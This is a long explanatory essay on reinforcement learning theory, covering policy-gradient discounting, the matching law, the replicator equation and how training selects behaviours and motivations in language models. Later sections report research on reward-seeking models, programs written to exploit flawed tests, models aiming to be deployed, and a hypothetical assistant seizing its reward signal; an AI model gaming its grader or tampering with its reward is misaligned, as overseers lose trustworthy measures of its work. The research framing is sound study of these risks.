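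The updates still work in this example because both are always positive, which makes both useful actions more likely. Nota and Thomas therefore built another example in which the updates fail completely. An agent makes two consequential choices, and a single parameter controls both, so the agent has the same probability of choosing action A each time. At the first choice, A gives +1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 and is followed by +100, while B gives +2 and is followed by −100. With γ at 0, the update credits each action only with its immediate reward. A's immediate reward is 2 higher at the first choice, but B's is 4 higher at the second, so the policy moves towards always choosing B.

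Always choosing B is the worst possible policy on either measure. It gets −1 on the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward, and −99 in total. Always choosing A gets +1 and +99. Following the correct gradient would have led to that policy, because γ^*t* would have removed the later choice from the update. Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. These examples depend on states sharing parameters, as states do in a neural network.

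Nota and Thomas also checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them leave out γ^*t*. Only one of the eight papers behind them pointed this out, and two made false claims about gradients. A revision from October 2026 specifies that the theorem covers updates summed over whole episodes from the current policy. It doesn't directly cover algorithms that reuse old data, rescale the gradient, or improve a temporary objective on a fixed batch of data, as PPO does. The result is best read as removing a guarantee, since Nota and Thomas accept that methods without γ^*t* have worked well in practice. They say the reason is still an open question.

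Training language models on questions with right and wrong answers avoids this problem if the whole answer counts as one action, because the episode then has only one step. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several popular methods do follow an objective in this setting. Each maximises the average, over questions, of some function of the probability *t* of answering correctly. For REINFORCE, the function is *t* itself. For rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, it is close to log *t*. For GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, it is close to arcsin √*t*.

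The choice of function changes which questions matter most. Under REINFORCE, a small improvement in success rate counts the same on every question. Under log *t*, it counts 50 times as much on a question the model gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. Under GRPO's function, it counts about five times as much, and the same is true of a question the model gets right 99% of the time. All three objectives are highest when every answer is correct. If the model can't achieve that, different policies may maximise the three objectives, and only REINFORCE's objective is the average success rate.

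### When payoffs depend on past choices

The theorem about tabular Q-learning applies when the expected reward for an action in a given state never changes. It did change in the box where pulling the right lever lowered the payoff of both levers, and a learner that kept no record of its past pulls earned half of what it could have. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008) traces this kind of failure to one missing term in the gradient.

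Let *p*ₐ be the probability of choosing option *a*, and *r*ₐ the average reward from choosing it. The average reward per choice is then the sum of *p*ₐ × *r*ₐ over all the options. If the learner changes one of its parameters slightly, the product rule gives:

change in average reward = sum of (change in pₐ) × rₐ + sum of pₐ × (change in rₐ)

The first sum, the choice term, is the effect of choosing some options more often and others less often. The second, the payoff term, is the effect of that change on each option's payoff. The payoff term is zero if payoffs are fixed, but usually not if they depend on past choices, because *r*ₐ is an average over the histories that the learner's policy produces.

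The payoff term is hard to estimate without a good model of the environment, so a learner might leave it out. The learner then stops changing once the choice term is zero. With two options, raising the probability of choosing option 1 lowers the probability of choosing option 2 by the same amount, so the choice term equals the change in *p*₁ multiplied by (*r*₁ − *r*₂). If the learner is still using both options, this is zero only when they yield the same average reward per choice. With more options, the same argument applies to every pair in use. So the learner ends up matching, which means dividing its choices so that every option in use yields the same average reward per choice.

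The derivation doesn't depend on any particular learning rule, but it assumes that the learner's parameters can shift the choice probabilities in any direction. Shared parameters may prevent this.

Sakai and Fukai illustrate it with a task in which the chance of a reward of 1 depends on the current choice and the one before. Option 1 pays 0 if the last choice was also option 1, and 1 if it was option 2. Option 2 pays 0.2 after option 1 and 0.4 after option 2. Suppose that the learner chooses option 1 with probability *p* every time, whatever it did before. The average payoffs are:

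option 1: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

option 2: 0.2 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 − 0.2p

The average reward is the sum of each payoff times the probability of choosing it, which is 0.4 + 0.4*p* − 0.8*p*². The choice term is (1 − *p*) − (0.4 − 0.2*p*) = 0.6 − 0.8*p* per unit of *p*. Raising *p* also lowers option 1's payoff at a rate of 1 and option 2's at a rate of 0.2, so the payoff term is −*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = −0.2 − 0.8*p*. The true slope is the sum of the two terms, 0.4 − 1.6*p*.

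| p | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Average reward | Choice term | Payoff term | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A learner that uses only the choice term settles at *p* = 0.75, where both options give a reward of 0.25. The best fixed probability is *p* = 0.25, which yields an average reward of 0.45. A learner that starts by choosing at random averages 0.40, and every update that makes the higher-reward option more likely lowers that average, until it falls to 0.25. At *p* = 0.25, option 1 gives more than twice the reward of option 2, but choosing it more often would still lower the average reward.

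### What the learner has to remember

A learner that doesn't use its memory can do no better than 0.45, but strictly alternating between the options earns 1 and 0.2 in turn, an average of 0.6. A learner can discover this strategy if its state includes its last choice.

With that state, each reward is constant. For example, option 1 gives a reward of 1 after option 2, whatever the learner's policy. Changing the policy changes how often each state occurs, but not what reward an action gives in a given state or which state follows, so the learner loses nothing by treating them as fixed. Sakai and Fukai prove that the matching rule agrees with the maximising one whenever the state is correct, meaning that the rest of the history doesn't help to predict the next reward or state. The learner can then reach the global maximum unless it gets stuck at a local one.

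They tested this with an actor-critic, an algorithm that adjusts its policy (the actor) using a running estimate of value (the critic). In a harder task, the reward depended on the current choice and the previous two. Choosing each option twice in a row earns the most, 0.9 per choice, but requires remembering both previous choices. The actor-critic reached this maximum when its state included both of those choices. With no memory, the best fixed choice probability earns about 0.64, and matching earns about 0.60. In the simulations, learners that remembered one previous choice or none earned less than even the best possible with that memory.

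The matching rule neglects its own effect on payoffs, but when the task has states it still has to count future reward. An example in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec, 1982) shows why. Option A pays off with probability 0.03 on every trial. For option B, a reward becomes available with probability 0.02 on each trial and stays available until the subject next chooses B. B's chance of paying off is therefore 0.02 immediately after it is chosen, 0.0396 one trial later, then 0.0588, and so on.

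- Choosing A twelve times and then B once earns 4.55 rewards per 100 trials, which is the maximum.
- Always choosing the option with the higher immediate chance of reward means strict alternation, which earns 3.48.
- Matching requires both options to pay 0.03 per choice, so it earns 3.00.

Strict alternation uses the correct state, the number of trials since the last B, but does not account for how waiting longer would make the next B more valuable. Matching does worse, yielding exactly as much reward as never choosing B. Under the best policy, choices of B are rewarded almost eight times as often as choices of A, which a matching learner treats as a reason to choose B more often. In Prelec's terms, a maximiser needs to know the marginal payoff, meaning how much the total would change with one more choice of B, rather than the average payoff from past choices of B.

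Sakai and Fukai suggest that matching may be so common in animals because the brain can't easily work out which parts of its history matter. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their mathematics doesn't test it. They also leave open the separate problem of how a learner finds the right state.

### Which algorithms match

Without states, the actor-critic settles at matching. It raises the probability of an action when the reward exceeds its running average and lowers it when the reward falls short, so its average change is zero when every option in use yields the average reward. REINFORCE behaves the same way. In the example with fixed levers, its average update equalled the slope of expected reward, but when rewards depend on past choices, the update contains only the choice term. In the first task Sakai and Fukai simulated, the actor-critic, melioration and two other rules all settled at matching.

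Q-learning without states didn't match in the same simulations. It keeps an estimate for each option and chooses by softmax, with a parameter β that controls how strongly it favours the higher estimate. To choose option 1 more than half the time, its estimate for option 1 must be higher, so the payoffs can't be equal. With β at 4, accurate estimates and choice probabilities balance at a *p* of about 0.61, which earns about 0.35. This is still below the maximum, and it's better than matching only because the randomness happens to keep *p* lower.

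Q-learning is also closer to matching than it looks. As β rises, the balance point moves towards 0.75. But at a β of 32, Sakai and Fukai's simulated learner ended up choosing only option 2, which yields 0.4, presumably because it had stopped trying option 1 and couldn't find out that it would now yield 1.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a more general result for environments in which payoffs depend directly on the policy. It applies to learners whose value estimates become accurate and whose choices come to favour only the highest estimate. If such a learner converges, every action it still uses must have the same value. For a learner without states that ignores later rewards, this is the matching condition again. If the learner also keeps trying every action, no unused action can be better under the final policy. In Sakai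 and Fukai's task, with payoffs treated as functions of *p*, only *p* = 0.75 meets both requirements. So a Q-learner that gradually gives up random choice must match there if it converges and keeps exploring enough.

Bell and colleagues' motivating example is a self-driving car. On any given day, careful driving may be safer and add little time. But if other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, and a test that varied the car's style at random from day to day wouldn't reveal this. In a simple numerical version of such problems, the reward for action A is 10 times the probability that the policy chooses A, and the reward for action B is always 5 higher than the reward for A. Always choosing A gives a reward of 10 and always choosing B gives 5, but a learner that keeps exploring can only converge to B. In some problems such learners never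 converge, for example when the only policy that meets both requirements is a random mixture and the learner always settles on a single action.

### The covariance rule

Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung proposed a way in which a brain could come to match without calculating anything about payoffs. In *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* (2006), they consider synapses, the connections between nerve cells, whose strength changes with the covariance between reward and neural activity. The covariance is positive when above-average activity tends to come with above-average reward. One rule of this kind is:

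change in strength = rate × reward × (activity − average activity)

Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 when the animal chooses option 1 and 0 when it chooses option 2. The average change in synaptic strength is then the learning rate × *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂). If a stronger synapse makes option 1 more likely, the animal shifts towards whichever option currently yields more reward and stops shifting when both yield the same. Loewenstein and Seung proved that matching is the general outcome of such rules. Later, *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* showed that with two options and slow learning, the average path to matching follows the replicator dynamics.

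Loewenstein and Seung also showed that the rule would maximise reward if the change in synaptic strength followed the sum of the covariances between reward and all past activity. Sakai and Fukai's first task shows why. The covariance between the current reward and the neuron's activity on the previous trial is *p*(1 − *p*)(−0.2 − 0.8*p*), which is the missing payoff term multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). Adding it to the covariance with current activity gives *p*(1 − *p*)(0.4 − 1.6*p*), which reaches zero at the best fixed probability, 0.25. One trial of memory is enough here, but if choices affect payoffs much later, the synapse needs a trace of activity that lasts as long, and the many irrelevant choices in between add noise.

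One worry about the covariance rule is that it requires the synapse to subtract an average exactly. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, simulated a synapse that subtracted only 90% of the average activity, and its strength grew steadily without limit. When he added a term that restrained this growth, the strengths still ended up far from their ideal values, but the choices stayed close to matching. They showed undermatching, which means they were divided slightly more evenly than the matching law predicts. The imperfect rule also made choices more sensitive to any built-in bias towards one option.

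Matching behaviour alone can't confirm the covariance rule, since the actor-critic and melioration also predict matching. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, a model of the fruit fly's brain needed a covariance-based rule to produce matching. This is evidence about that model's circuit rather than about brains in general. Loewenstein and Seung suggested a more direct test, in which an experimenter would make reward depend on random fluctuations in a neuron's activity as well as on the animal's choices, and check whether behaviour changes as the covariance rule predicts.

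## Learning as selection among behaviours

A learner that strengthens whatever earned reward resembles a population under natural selection. Actions that earn more than average make up a growing share of what the learner does, just as animals that leave more offspring than average make up a growing share of the population. For one simple learning rule, the resemblance is exact on average, but the average can reach the maximum while individual learners fall short of it.

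### Cross's rule

The economist John Cross published the rule in 1973. The learner stores only the probability of each action, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. After action *a* gives a reward *r*, the probabilities change as follows, where α is the step size:

chosen action: new pₐ = pₐ + α × r × (1 − pₐ)

any other action: new p = p − α × r × p

The probability of the chosen action moves a fraction αr of the way towards 1. The probability of every other action shrinks by the same fraction, so the probabilities still add up to 1. Like REINFORCE, the rule strengthens whatever the learner just did.

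Let *u*ₐ be the average reward from action *a*, and ū the learner's average reward over everything it does. With probability *p*ₐ the learner chooses *a*, which then gains αuₐ(1 − pₐ) on average. Otherwise it chooses something else, and *a* loses αpₐ times the reward from that other action. Altogether:

expected change in pₐ = α × pₐ × [uₐ − pₐuₐ − (sum of p × u over the other actions)]

The two subtracted terms add up to ū, so:

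expected change in pₐ = α × pₐ × (uₐ − ū)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of different types change in a population.

Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.8 and the right lever 0.4, the learner is equally likely to pull either, and α is 0.1. A left pull raises the probability of pulling left to 0.54, and a right pull lowers it to 0.48. The average of the two is 0.51, and the replicator equation gives the same increase, 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.01. Expected reward rises from 0.600 to 0.604. As long as rewards are fixed, the average step raises expected reward by α times the variance of the rewards, until every action still in use gives the same reward.

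No learner ever takes that average step, however. This one moves to 0.54 or to 0.48.

### One learner and the average of many

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, worked out when an individual learner's path follows the equation. They let the step size shrink towards zero while the learner acts proportionally more often. The random ups and downs then cancel out, and over any finite time the learner's path approaches the replicator path. For the two levers with α at 0.1, the replicator path rises from 50% left pulls to about 98% in 100 pulls. With α at 0.01, the same rise takes 1,000 pulls, but individual learners stay closer to the path.

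With a fixed step size, a learner can settle permanently on the worse lever. If α is 0.5, each right pull cuts the probability of pulling left by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.32. This probability shrinks so quickly that about 5% of learners never pull the left lever. With α at 0.1, the chance of never pulling it is only about 1 in 2 million, though a learner can also settle on the worse lever after trying both.

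A learner that has settled permanently on an inferior behaviour will not improve with more time. Börgers and Sarin's theorem covers a finite time as the steps get smaller, so it doesn't establish where a learner with a given step size ends up. Maximisation is guaranteed only in the limit, and any real learner has some chance of missing the maximum.

Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, suggests that a single learner would follow the limit path if it had infinite memory, the counterpart of an infinite population in biology. Such a learner would gather endless experience with one policy before changing it. Barfuss simulated learners related to Q-learning that collected a batch of experience before each of 100 policy changes. With 5,000 steps per batch, their paths closely matched the limit path, but each learner needed about half a million steps.

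A version that replayed stored experiences needed only 5,100 steps. It still matched the path well when it learned alone, but not when two learners played against each other, because its memory did not account for the other player's actions.

Sometimes even the limit falls short of the maximum. Börgers and Sarin found that when their conditions fail, the limit combines the replicator equation with an effect called probability matching. A learner showing this effect tends to choose each option as often as that option is the right one, which is different from matching in the sense of equal average payoffs. A rule that learns from losses as well as wins can produce it. Suppose exactly one lever pays on each pull, the left one 70% of the time, and the learner shifts towards whichever lever was right. The expected change in the probability of pulling left is then α(0.7 − *p*), so the learner settles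 around 70% left pulls. It wins 58% of the time, whereas always pulling left would win 70%.

A learner's reward may also depend on what other learners do. Suppose two learners each choose between cooperating and defecting. They get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always yields 0.2 more than cooperating, so under the replicator equation its share grows until both learners always defect. If they start at even odds, their average reward falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

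*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes learners in this position as pursuing a moving target. The survey also covers extensions of the replicator link to Q-learning and to games with several states, where the difficulty remains. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other players as part of a fixed environment is exactly right only while those players have stopped learning.

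### Policy gradients and the replicator equation

Developers mostly train neural networks with policy gradients rather than Cross's rule. Only some types of policy gradient follow the replicator equation, even in the simplest case, with one situation, exact gradients and a separate score for each action.

The natural policy gradient changes each action's score in proportion to *u*ₐ − ū. In the limit of small steps, the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. The plain softmax gradient changes each score in proportion to *p*ₐ(*u*ₐ − ū). An action's current probability therefore affects its update twice, once in the change to its score and again when softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

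With three actions, this can reverse the direction of change. The growth rates below are relative to each action's current probability and per unit of step size.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Growth, replicator equation | Growth, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.01 | +43% | −2% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.60 | +23% | +11% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.39 | −37% | −17% |

A is the best action and grows fastest under the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient it becomes rarer, because B's score rises so much faster that B takes probability from both other actions. Li and colleagues used this same weakness to build environments in which learning takes exponentially long. So "whatever earns more spreads" is only a rough guide to training with plain gradients, and is least reliable for rare behaviours.

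### Strategies in language models

A language model has too many possible answers to track individually, so researchers group them into strategies. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how training can collapse a model's range of strategies, derives an equation for how training changes the probability of a single answer. Apart from noise, the change is the step size times the answer's current probability times a sum over all possible answers. Each answer's contribution to the sum depends on how likely it is, how its reward compares with the others, and how strongly training on it affects the answer in question.

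The last factor has no counterpart in Cross's rule, where rewarding one action affects the others only by reducing their probability. A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so rewarding one proof by induction may also make its other proofs by induction more likely, including bad ones. A behaviour can therefore spread because it resembles a successful one, even if it is never rewarded itself.

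*Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies a replicator-style equation to language models whose answers are checked by an unreliable verifier, such as a set of software tests with gaps. The equation shows how the verifier's errors can either slow learning down or change where it ends up. If the tests accept 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, correct programs have an advantage of 0.7 and still take over, though more slowly than under perfect tests. If the tests accept 60% of correct programs and 70% of programs written to exploit them, the advantage is −0.1 and the exploits take over, so selection raises measured reward while the model gets worse at the task.

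The replicator equation also cannot introduce a new behaviour, since a share of zero stays at zero. A language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, but a sequence that needs billions of attempts to appear is absent in practice. This matters if training only selects among things the model could already do. To investigate this, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on basic rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it further with a reward only for correct final answers. Because they knew everything in the original training data and could check each rewriting step, they could look for procedures that the data did not contain.

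Real training runs also stop well before any limit. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The model's capabilities were still improving as the company added computing power, with no sign of a plateau. There is no reason to think the resulting policy had the highest possible expected return.

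### From behaviours to motivations

Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies selection to cognitive patterns rather than to the actions or strategies discussed so far. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside a model that influences the model's actions. It might be as narrow as a habit of grabbing rubbish when it appears in the middle of the visual field, or as broad as a tendency to think about what the grader wants. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the model's actions.

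Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The graph shows how a pattern affects the agent's behaviour, how that behaviour affects reward, and how reward affects whether the pattern still has influence when people use the model. They predict that a pattern will gain influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected. Their prediction also depends on how likely the pattern was before any selection.

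They compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes a prior probability. The replicator equation makes the comparison precise, because each update changes the logarithm of the odds between two patterns by α times the difference in their rewards, just as evidence adds to the log-odds of a hypothesis. Suppose α is 0.1 and a pattern appears in one attempt in a thousand and earns 0.1 more than its only rival. It needs about 690 updates to become as common as the rival. If it starts ten times rarer, it needs about 230 more.

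If two patterns of behaviour earn the same reward, their relative odds never change, so the one that was more likely at the start stays more likely. Predicting that training will produce reward-seekers therefore requires a reason to think that seeking reward earns more in some situations or was already common before training.

Even then, other aims may do equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons why reward-seeking is a natural guess: it is a simple goal, and it leads to high reward without unnecessary reasoning. But the same reasons favour a wider range of aims connected with being selected. A model might aim to be the version that its developers keep and deploy. This weakens the prediction that a selected model will seek reward in particular, but not the worry that it will pursue something other than the task.

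Simplicity also affects the order in which policies appear. Work from 2026 on stagewise policy development found that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return and the best possible. Suppose the exit is the only red object in nine mazes out of ten. "Go to the red thing" is easy to learn and succeeds in most mazes, so early training strengthens it. Only the remaining mazes favour a policy that can recognise an exit of any colour, so that policy develops later, if at all. An agent partway through training may therefore be following a simpler rule that works well in common situations and fails predictably in rare ones, rather than trying to maximise reward and making random mistakes.

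The behavioral selection model leaves out some things that matter more as AIs become more capable. One commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs, but the model does not cover it. An AI that reflects on its aims could change which ones guide it, regardless of how much reward they earned. Another commenter asked what happens when an AI keeps learning after its release. Selection then never ends, so a prediction of the AI's motivations has to specify a time.

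### A race between reward-seeking and local skills

*Physics of RL*, an essay of March 2026, turns these ideas into a toy model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and then acts on that reasoning, and all the others. In each training environment:

expected reward = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Here *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt. The average reward from such attempts is *x*, the reward-seeking skill, and the average from all the others is *y*, the local skill. The essay calls *x* and *y* conditional skills because each is the expected reward given one kind of attempt. The skill gap is positive if *x* is higher than *y*.

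All three quantities change during training. When the skill gap is positive, *p* rises. Each skill also improves with practice, so the more common kind of attempt gets better faster. Learnability is how much a quantity changes for a given amount of practice. Transfer is how much training in one environment changes the same quantity in another.

Both skills can eventually reach perfection, so training does not have to produce reward-seeking. If reward-seeking is rare at first but earns more, it spreads, while the common local skill gets nearly all the practice and catches up. The outcome depends on which happens faster. Within a single environment, reward-seeking can win by starting with a large enough advantage or by improving fast enough to overtake the local skill.

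Adding environments changes which behaviours training favours if some behaviours transfer more widely than others. Thinking about what a grader will accept may help with programming, mathematics and web searches, while a trick for passing one set of programming tests probably helps only there. Training in a hundred environments would then strengthen the habit of thinking about the grader in all of them, but each local trick in only one.

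Suppose 1% of attempts are initially reward-seeking and earn 0.7 in every environment, held fixed for simplicity, while the others rely on local skills and start at 0.5. Assume also plain softmax gradients and equal learnabilities, and that the habit of reward-seeking transfers fully between environments while local skills don't transfer at all. By a rough calculation, the local skill in a single environment reaches 0.7 before the share of reward-seeking attempts rises noticeably above 1%. It takes roughly 300 environments for that share to reach half before the local skills catch up, or roughly 3,000 if it starts at 0.1%.

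*Physics of RL* similarly reports that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and that the relation is close to a straight line on log-log axes. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments, where learning transferred more between similar environments. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking earns more on average than local skills and transfers at least as well.

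The argument depends mostly on those two assumptions. If local skills start out better and stay better, adding environments can instead make reward-seeking decline faster. The essay acknowledges this and proposes measuring the quantities directly. Researchers would train language models to have known skill gaps, make reward-seeking common enough to study, and run reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. They could then check whether the measured gaps and transfers predict what happens when the same models train in several environments at once.

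### Objections to the toy model

One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for the capacity each skill uses. A network's capacity is limited, and one skill that works everywhere uses less of it than thousands that each work in one place. With such a penalty, reward-seeking might win however rare it was at first. But the commenter also saw how the penalty could work against it. Knowing what a grader rewards is of little use to a network that can't write the program. If reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, it uses extra capacity that may be better spent improving that skill. Some developers also penalise long reasoning, which would discourage thinking about the grader more directly. The lack of a capacity penalty is a real gap, but we don't know in which direction it makes the model wrong.

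The toy model also assumes that practice in ordinary attempts does not improve reward-seeking ones. This is surely false for programming, since a model that learns to write better code can use that ability whatever its motive. The essay acknowledges this and notes that correcting the assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, because the rare reward-seeking attempts would benefit from practice in the more common ordinary ones.

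A more serious objection is that general skills need not involve reward-seeking. The same commenter pointed to arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders. Another commenter added that this is true of most of the abstract reasoning that developers hope to get from training. The toy model has only two kinds of attempt, so everything that transfers well counts as reward-seeking by assumption.

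Suppose a third kind of attempt begins with the model working out what the user wants and then trying to do it. That habit is useful in programming, mathematics and web searches too, so varied training strengthens it just as it strengthens reward-seeking. The two compete only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Varied training therefore favours general aims over narrow tricks, but by itself it doesn't favour reward-seeking over a general aim of being helpful. The case for that further claim rests on Christiano's argument, and on how often getting the reward differs from doing the task in ways the model can predict.

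Another commenter asked what counts as reward-seeking, using the example of a health assistant rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise for ever, or offer friendly advice. The commenter said it is easy to confuse whether the assistant plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something it could change. An assistant could carefully plan a lifetime of forced exercise without ever thinking about how its reward is computed. The essay's author counts an assistant as reward-seeking only if it thinks about the grading process and optimises for it, and says such an assistant might well give friendly advice. So the toy model predicts a style of reasoning, but not whether the resulting behaviour is good or bad.

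### Measuring selection during training

The toy model's central quantities were invented for the purpose, and no one had measured them when the essay appeared. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses measured quantities. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework separates the training pressures that change a trait's rate, which is how often the trait appears.

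The replicator equation provides the simplest example of such a pressure. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others average 0.5. The overall average is 0.52, so the equation predicts that the rate of mentions will rise by α × 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.52), or 0.018α. This equals α times the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward. Covariance with reward also drove the changes in Loewenstein and Seung's synapses.

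In a neural network, this covariance can't fully explain how common a trait becomes. All attempts share parameters, so training on attempts that never mention the grader may still change how often the model mentions it. A trait could then become more common without earning any extra reward. Developers who see such an increase could fix the grader if the trait earns reward, but this might do little if the trait is spreading because it resembles something else.

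Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. They hope such measurements will give people a common basis for settling arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model gives the same result, because when a fixed amount of training covers more environments, each local skill gets less practice, while a strategy that works everywhere gets as much as before.

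The prediction still allows for other general strategies, and it depends on where training starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines that dependence with another simple model, in which behaviours that are already common tend to become even more common relative to others. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes how this can also happen to motivations, since reward makes a behaviour more skilful and strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of the model's other motivations. A model that starts out fixing bugs because the user asked may then get better at fixing bugs and more inclined to do things because users ask. If it starts out fixing them to please the grader, the same rewards could strengthen that motive instead.

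Højmark and colleagues found more reward-seeking in later versions of o3, an OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Differences in starting point or in variety of training might help to explain this, but the two models differ in many other ways, so we can't yet tell from this comparison which difference matters.

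## Choice experiments with animals and people

When a learner's choices change the rewards on offer, shifting towards whichever option currently gives more will leave it with less reward than it could have had. Psychologists have looked for this mistake in pigeons, rats and people for more than forty years. Their experiments test the as-if claim, that an animal or person behaves as a maximiser of reward would.

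### The matching law

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein described a regularity in how animals divide their behaviour between two sources of reward:

B₁ / B₂ = R₁ / R₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are how often the animal chooses each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it gets from each. For example, an animal that gets two-thirds of its food in one place spends about two-thirds of its foraging time there. The equation can be rearranged as R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, which is the matching condition that both options give the same average reward per choice.

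Herrnstein wrote in *Rational Choice Theory* that by 1990 several hundred experiments, most of them with animals, had roughly fitted this law. He and William Vaughan explained the pattern by melioration. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives the formal version, in which an option's share of choices grows while its local rate of reward is higher than the other option's. The local rate is the reward from an option divided by the time spent on it. The shares stop changing at matching, as they do for Sakai and Fukai's learners that leave out the payoff term.

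The matching law also holds for fruit flies. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, single flies walked through a Y-shaped arena and chose between two odours. The reward was a pulse of light that activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. Eighteen flies each made 240 choices, and the chances of reward changed every 80 choices. Each odour's share of the choices roughly matched its share of the rewards, with slight undermatching, meaning that the flies chose the more rewarded odour a little less often than the law predicts.

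The flies' behaviour was a poor fit to a rule of repeating rewarded choices and switching after unrewarded ones. After the chances of reward changed, the flies took 15 to 20 choices to settle into a new pattern. A fly therefore seems to base its expectation of reward on many past rewards. The covariance-based rule in the study's brain model needs such an expectation to produce matching. When the researchers removed a dopamine receptor from the cells that represent odours, the flies showed no detectable learning.

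### Schedules on which matching costs little

A matching animal may also be maximising. It depends on the schedule, the experimenter's rule for when a response pays.

On a ratio schedule, every response has the same chance of producing food. Suppose one key gives food once in 20 pecks on average and another once in 40. A maximiser should peck only the first key, and a meliorator will eventually do the same. The matching law also holds, trivially, because the second key then gets no pecks and gives no food.

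Herrnstein and Donald Loveland found in 1975 that pigeons choosing between two ratio schedules usually got the most reward per response. This is good evidence that pigeons can find the maximum when their choices don't affect the payoffs, but melioration predicts the same result just as well.

Interval schedules have a different problem, which is that they give a maximiser little reason to prefer one division of its time to another. On these schedules, a clock makes a reward available after a random time, and the reward stays available until the animal's next response. Suppose the left key's clock averages 30 seconds and the right key's 60, and both run all the time. A pigeon that switches often enough will collect nearly 120 rewards an hour from the left and 60 from the right, however it divides its time. If it divides its time equally, it gets about 240 rewards per hour spent on the left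 and 120 per hour spent on the right. If it spends two-thirds of its time on the left, it gets about 180 per hour spent on either key. Matching therefore equalises the returns but barely changes the total. The fruit-fly task has the same weakness, because uncollected rewards stayed available there too.

Prelec found that, on the schedules he studied, matching and maximising predict the same behaviour exactly when the predictions of either satisfy Luce's choice axiom. Under that axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. He thought the evidence strongly favoured matching, because subjects seemed not to respond to marginal payoffs. Kagel, Battalio and Green, in *Matching versus maximizing*, replied that his arguments about marginal payoffs had several flaws, and presented data that maximising described better. To decide between the two theories,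 an experimenter needs a schedule on which matching yields much less reward than maximising.

### Making matching expensive

Herrnstein liked to explain such a schedule with a tennis problem. A player whose opponent has come to the net can hit a lob or a passing shot, and both work better as a surprise. A lob wins the point 90% of the time when the opponent doesn't expect it and 10% when the opponent does. For a passing shot, the figures are 40% and 30%. If the opponent expects each shot as often as the player has recently used it, and *L* is the share of lobs, then:

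lob wins: 0.9 − 0.8L

passing shot wins: 0.3 + 0.1L

Almost everyone who accepted the problem told Herrnstein they would use whichever shot was currently working better. That strategy settles at two-thirds lobs, where both shots win about 37% of points. The best share of lobs is about 39%, which wins about 44% of points. At that share a lob wins 59% of the time and a passing shot only 34%, so the player has to hit passing shots most of the time even though they work less well.

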